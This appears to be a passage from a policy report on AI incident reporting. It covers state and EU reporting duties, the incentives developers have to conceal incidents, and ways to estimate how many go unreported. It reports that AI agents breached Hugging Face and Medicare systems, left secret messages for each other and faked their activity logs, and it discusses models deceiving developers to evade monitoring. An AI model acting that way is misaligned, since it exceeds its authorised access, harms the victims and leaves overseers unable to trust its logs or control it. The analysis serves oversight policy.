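| Fraud with deepfakes | Bank losses, police complaints | The system that made the fake |
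| Unfair credit decisions | Lenders' records of applicants | Permission to examine them |
| Misbehaviour inside a developer's tests | None outside the company | An audit or a leak |

Suicide totals are of little use as an anchor, even though governments register every death. Suppose a country has 50,000 suicides a year and chatbots contributed to 100 of them. The yearly total varies by more than 200 through chance alone, so those 100 deaths would be undetectable in it. Someone would have to investigate deaths individually. If coroners checked the phones and computers of a random 2,000 of those who died, they would expect to find about four cases that involved a chatbot. That is a small number, but it would come from a sample that neither the developer nor the press had chosen, and researchers could compare it with the number of such deaths in the databases.

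Even well-investigated deaths can be too rare to rank developers by. Barnett and Wang point out that an airline that averages one fatal accident per decade has a 37% chance of a decade without any and a 26% chance of having two or more. The records of two equally dangerous AI companies could easily differ this much. We could learn something from deaths about the whole industry years before we could use them to distinguish between developers.

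Victims notice some break-ins by AI agents and miss others. Hugging Face noticed the one it suffered in July 2026, but the agency that runs Australia's Medicare learned of its own only from an OpenAI email. Victims' logs therefore provide an independent check on developers' disclosures only if somebody reads them. Researchers could ask a random sample of likely targets, such as public data sites, to search their logs for traces that known agents leave, and then check how many of the intrusions the developers had disclosed. This method would still miss agents that left no recognisable trace.

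Most of what happens in developers' own training and tests leaves no outside record, so evidence would have to come from an auditor or an employee willing to talk.

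## Whether reporting duties bring hidden incidents out

Governments can also order developers to report what happens in their training and tests. Such an order reduces how much is concealed only if it covers the incidents that developers hide, if ignoring it has consequences for them, and if the public eventually learns what the reports contain. If the reports stay secret, the government may know about the incidents while the public still does not.

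### What the state laws require

California passed the first American duty of this kind. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to frontier developers, meaning those that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer that discovers a "critical safety incident" must report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

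- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their theft or alteration, if death or bodily injury results;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's deception of its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

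A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, uses the same definition, but the deadline is shorter. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe it did. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and also allows 72 hours, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

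The effect of a reporting deadline depends on when it starts as well as how long it is. California's starts at discovery, and a developer could argue that it hasn't discovered an incident until it has finished investigating. OpenAI gave a similar reason for waiting a month to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. A deadline that starts at "reasonable belief" leaves less room for that argument.

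California can fine a developer with annual revenue above $500 million up to $1 million for failing to report. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty, but the law sets no fine for them. New York's fines rise to $3 million for repeated violations, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* gives the same figures for Illinois. These fines are small for companies of that size. If a developer puts the chance of discovery at one in ten, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $100,000, and a lawsuit over the incident could easily cost more.

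Reporting an incident to a state doesn't make it public. California and New York exempt the reports from their public-records laws and will release only anonymised totals, so an incident that a developer reports on time can still remain in the concealed part. A developer may also have to report the same incident to all three states. Without names or dates, outsiders can't remove the duplicates from the totals or match the incidents to those in the public databases.

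SB 53 also makes concealment riskier by protecting employees who report serious dangers or violations of the law. But it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that outside firms that evaluate models get no protection from retaliation. One such firm, Irregular, knew about the Gemini intrusions for about seven weeks before the public did.

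### Why the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026 that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold", the news site Mission Local reports. A spokesperson for the office said the state didn't intend the law to cover every security breach at an AI company.

The wording of the law supports this view, though not conclusively. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares the breach with each part of the definition. Three of the four categories require more actual harm than the breach caused, so only the fourth, deception, could apply. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, but in July the public couldn't tell whether they had tried to hide what they did. The test measured hacking ability and wasn't designed to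 provoke deception, so the exception for tests probably doesn't apply. The hardest condition to meet is a materially greater catastrophic risk, because the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

The evidence of deception has become stronger since then. In late August, about two weeks after Snow spoke, the research nonprofit METR reported that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. The case now depends mainly on whether the breach showed a greater risk of catastrophe, which reasonable people can dispute. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes the breach would have fallen under SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

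Arnold and Llerena point out a circularity in the law. Officials often can't judge whether an incident involved deception or revealed a greater risk until they have the details a report should supply. The developer has to make that judgement first, and if it decides the incident doesn't qualify, the state receives no report to review.

A low count of reported incidents would be hard to interpret. A total of zero, for example, could mean that no incident crossed the reporting threshold, that developers misjudged some that did, or that developers hid them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California State Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The first annual total is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

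### Europe, OpenAI's own deadlines and Washington

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office without undue delay. A code of practice adds details for the companies that sign it. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety policies, signatories must file a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The reports must cover the harm, the people affected, the chain of events and the root cause. California's SB 53 requires only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies for reporting and whether it involved internal use. A developer could therefore comply with SB 53 while disclosing little about how severe an incident was.

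OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, although it may not have been required to. Fischer and Presta explain that the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property. The European Commission's guidance adds cybersecurity breaches but isn't binding. The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

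Other developers could conclude from this that thin reports get companies into trouble, or that any report does. The second would encourage silence, and a lawsuit has since made that conclusion more tempting. California sued OpenAI over the breach on 16 November, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). The state blames a lack of safeguards, so the suit concerns the harm rather than the disclosure, and Hugging Face had already made the breach public. But a developer whose incident nobody has noticed may see the suit as a reason to keep quiet.

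Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported in August that OpenAI itself wanted California to strengthen SB 53. The company may have a commercial reason. Arnold and Llerena note that companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones, and a duty that applied to everyone would reduce that disadvantage.

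In September, OpenAI introduced its own framework for reporting misalignment (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). It sets deadlines of 6 and 12 business days. The longer deadline, about 16 calendar days, is a little over half the time OpenAI took to tell Australia about the Medicare breach after documenting it. The framework also covers more than the state laws do, because a model can act against its developer's intentions without hurting anyone. But the deadlines are voluntary, so OpenAI can change them, and it decides which events count. Google used that kind of discretion over the Gemini intrusions.

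According to Hoefer, the White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for reporting them. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance. It covers near misses and "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. It also asks developers to keep tamper-resistant logs and analyse root causes. The Hugging Face breach, which California's threshold excluded, seems to fit the definition of a control incident easily. At the end of November, the United States still had no federal law that clearly required companies to report such events.

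### More reports, with less harm or more

In September 2026 the think tank GovAI recommended seven changes to reporting rules. The three-choice model helps to separate the different ways these changes work. In that model, a developer with 100 risky projects prevents each harm, reports it or hides it, whichever costs least. The table starts from the example in which the developer reports 28 harms and hides 21, then makes one change at a time.

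| Change | Reports | Hidden harms | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 28 | 21 | 49 |
| Concealment costs twice as much | 34 | 10.5 | 44.5 |
| Disclosure penalty falls by a third | 48 | 16 | 64 |
| Half of the prevented harms count as near misses | 53.5 | 21 | 49 |

Reports rise in every case. Harm falls when concealment becomes more expensive, because the developer prevents some harms that it would otherwise have hidden. Harm rises when the disclosure penalty falls, because the developer has less reason to prevent it. The wider definition adds 25.5 near misses to the count and leaves harm unchanged, assuming the developer reports them all and otherwise behaves as before.

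The next table applies this reasoning to the recommendations in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The predictions are inferred from the model, not taken from GovAI.

| Proposal | Main effect on the developer | Reported count | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report near misses | Widens what counts | Up | No direct change |
| Include training, testing and internal use | Widens what counts | Up | Little direct change |
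| Investigate serious cases independently | Raises the concealment cost and the disclosure penalty | Up or down | Down |
| Make agents easier to trace to a developer | Raises the concealment cost | Up | Down |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Raises the concealment cost | Up | Down |
| Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports | Lowers the disclosure penalty | Up | Up, unless liability for the harm remains |
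| Require repairs and share the lessons | Prevents repeat incidents | Down later | Down |

These predictions apply to the public count only if someone publishes the reports. If the reports stay confidential, as in California and New York, the rise will appear only in the regulators' files and annual totals.

The Hugging Face case illustrates why GovAI wants independent investigations. OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research study only 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities weeks earlier. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards or response had worked. A compulsory investigation would make it harder for a company to admit an incident while hiding how serious it was, but it would also increase the penalty for every admission. If it raised the model's maximum concealment cost from 2 to 3 and the disclosure penalty from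 0.6 to 0.7, reports would fall from 28 to 23 and harm from 49 to 38. A regulator might then see fewer reports and wrongly conclude that a successful policy had increased concealment.

Data-retention rules would prevent an easy form of concealment, in which a developer deletes its logs early and leaves little for anyone to find. They would also help developers find incidents they missed at the time. Anthropic and OpenAI both found old break-ins in 2026 only because they still had the records.

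Safe harbours are harder to assess. In the model, everything a developer loses when a harm becomes known counts as a single penalty, so protecting developers that report a harm also protects them from the consequences of causing it. A narrower safe harbour could preserve more of the incentive to prevent harm by barring plaintiffs from using the report in court but leaving them free to sue with other evidence. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 think-tank proposal, suggests adding a deposit alongside safe harbours. Developers that join a voluntary scheme would pay the deposit and get it back gradually if they took part in good faith. A developer that hid an incident would risk losing the rest, so the deposit would raise the cost of concealment without making honest reports more expensive.

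Other industries have found it hard to use one system both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed nine industries, including nuclear power and healthcare, and concluded that such systems are rare because the prospect of fines deters people from volunteering information. American aviation separates the two functions by having NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, run the voluntary reporting system, so it can guarantee anonymity. Illinois combines them by requiring developers to report to the attorney general, the only official who can fine them under the law. The conflict matters less there than in a voluntary scheme because the reports are compulsory, but the risk of a fine still gives developers a reason to decide that a borderline incident doesn't qualify.

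### What could go wrong

The most familiar objection to reporting duties is that reporting takes time, especially in the first days of an incident, when engineers should be containing it. This objection is weak against California's form, which is short. It would be stronger if regulators demanded a root-cause analysis within 72 hours, but Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring only a brief notice at first and a full report after the developer has resolved the incident.

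Developers might also report too much to protect themselves. Suppose they file 5,000 reports a year, of which 50 are serious, and an agency has time to examine 500. If it picks them at random, it will see about five of the serious ones. Over-reporting is unlikely under the present state laws, since no breakout has clearly met their threshold. It would become a real danger if developers had to report near misses through the same channel as serious harm. A regulator that widens the definition should therefore let developers submit minor events in periodic batches.

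A reporting duty could do more damage by discouraging developers from looking for incidents, because they don't have to report what they haven't discovered. The invented figures below describe a developer whose systems cause 100 incidents a year.

| | Reported | Concealed | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the duty | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| After the duty, with less monitoring | 36 | 4 | 60 |

Just as many incidents occur as before, but the company now misses 60 of them instead of 40. It has less chance of fixing what it doesn't notice, so harm could well rise later. An auditor who checked only the company's known incidents would still be impressed, because reports have risen by a fifth and concealment has almost disappeared.

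SB 53 only partly prevents developers from avoiding a duty to report by investigating less. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of "any assessment" they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer that makes fewer assessments has less to send. They must also publish and follow a plan for assessing such risks, but they write the plan themselves. Arnold and Llerena recommend minimum requirements for risk assessments to prevent this kind of avoidance. The same reasoning supports a minimum level of monitoring.

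### Reading a rise in reports

After a new duty takes effect, reports can rise even if the number of incidents falls. Incidents that outsiders discover by themselves offer a way to check whether this has happened. Suppose victims and journalists find 20 incidents in 2026, five of which developers had already reported. In 2027 they again find 20, of which developers had already reported 15. Over the same period, the total number of reports from developers rises from 30 to 60. If the incidents that outsiders find are typical, developers reported a quarter of all incidents in the first year and three quarters in the second. The total number of incidents therefore fell by a third, from 30/0.25 = 120 to 60/0.75 = 80, while reports doubled.

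With so few cases, the ranges are wide, at roughly 60 to 350 incidents in the first year and 65 to 120 in the second, so the fall could be due to chance. The method also can't estimate incidents that never leave a developer's own computers, because outsiders can't discover them. If the reports are confidential, only the agencies that hold them can do the matching.

Other details can help explain a rise in reports. If developers have become more candid, they should report incidents sooner after finding them and disclose more of the severe ones they used to withhold. If the definition has widened, the increase should disappear when researchers apply the old definition to both years. If developers are reporting defensively, most of the additional reports should be trivial.

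In the three-choice model, a developer that finds harm hard to hide reports more harms but causes fewer, so a regulator that penalises developers by their number of reports would punish the safer one. Regulators can avoid rewarding secrecy by reserving their heaviest penalties for incidents that a developer knew about and didn't report. However, Wei and Heim note that regulators sometimes avoid seeking reports that could make the regulators themselves look bad.

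### What to record before 2027

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy. It will be hard to tell whether the reporting duties themselves work, because there is no good comparison group. New York's and Illinois's duties both begin on 1 January 2027, and California's already apply to the leading American developers. Researchers will mostly have to compare the same companies before and after that date, while their models, the amount of use and the federal rules also change.

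Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, starting in January 2028, a year after its duty to report begins. If the prospect of an audit leads developers to report incidents they would otherwise hide, reports should rise again around that time, even though the definition of an incident stays the same.

For each incident of 2026, researchers should record when it happened, when the developer noticed it, when the victim, a regulator and the public each learned of it, and who revealed it first. They also need enough detail to classify it under the state, European and federal definitions, so that counts stay comparable if the rules later change. Developers would have to supply figures on how hard they looked for incidents, such as the number of test runs and user sessions, the share they monitored and the number of transcripts they reviewed.

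Developers should also preserve a random sample of their logs from late 2026, because a later audit can't recover deleted logs. An auditor could then compare that sample with one from 2027 and estimate the change in harm without relying on reports. If agents do harm in 0.08% of sessions, as in the earlier audit example, the auditor would need about 150,000 sessions from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-third fall in that rate. Software could help find the harmful sessions.
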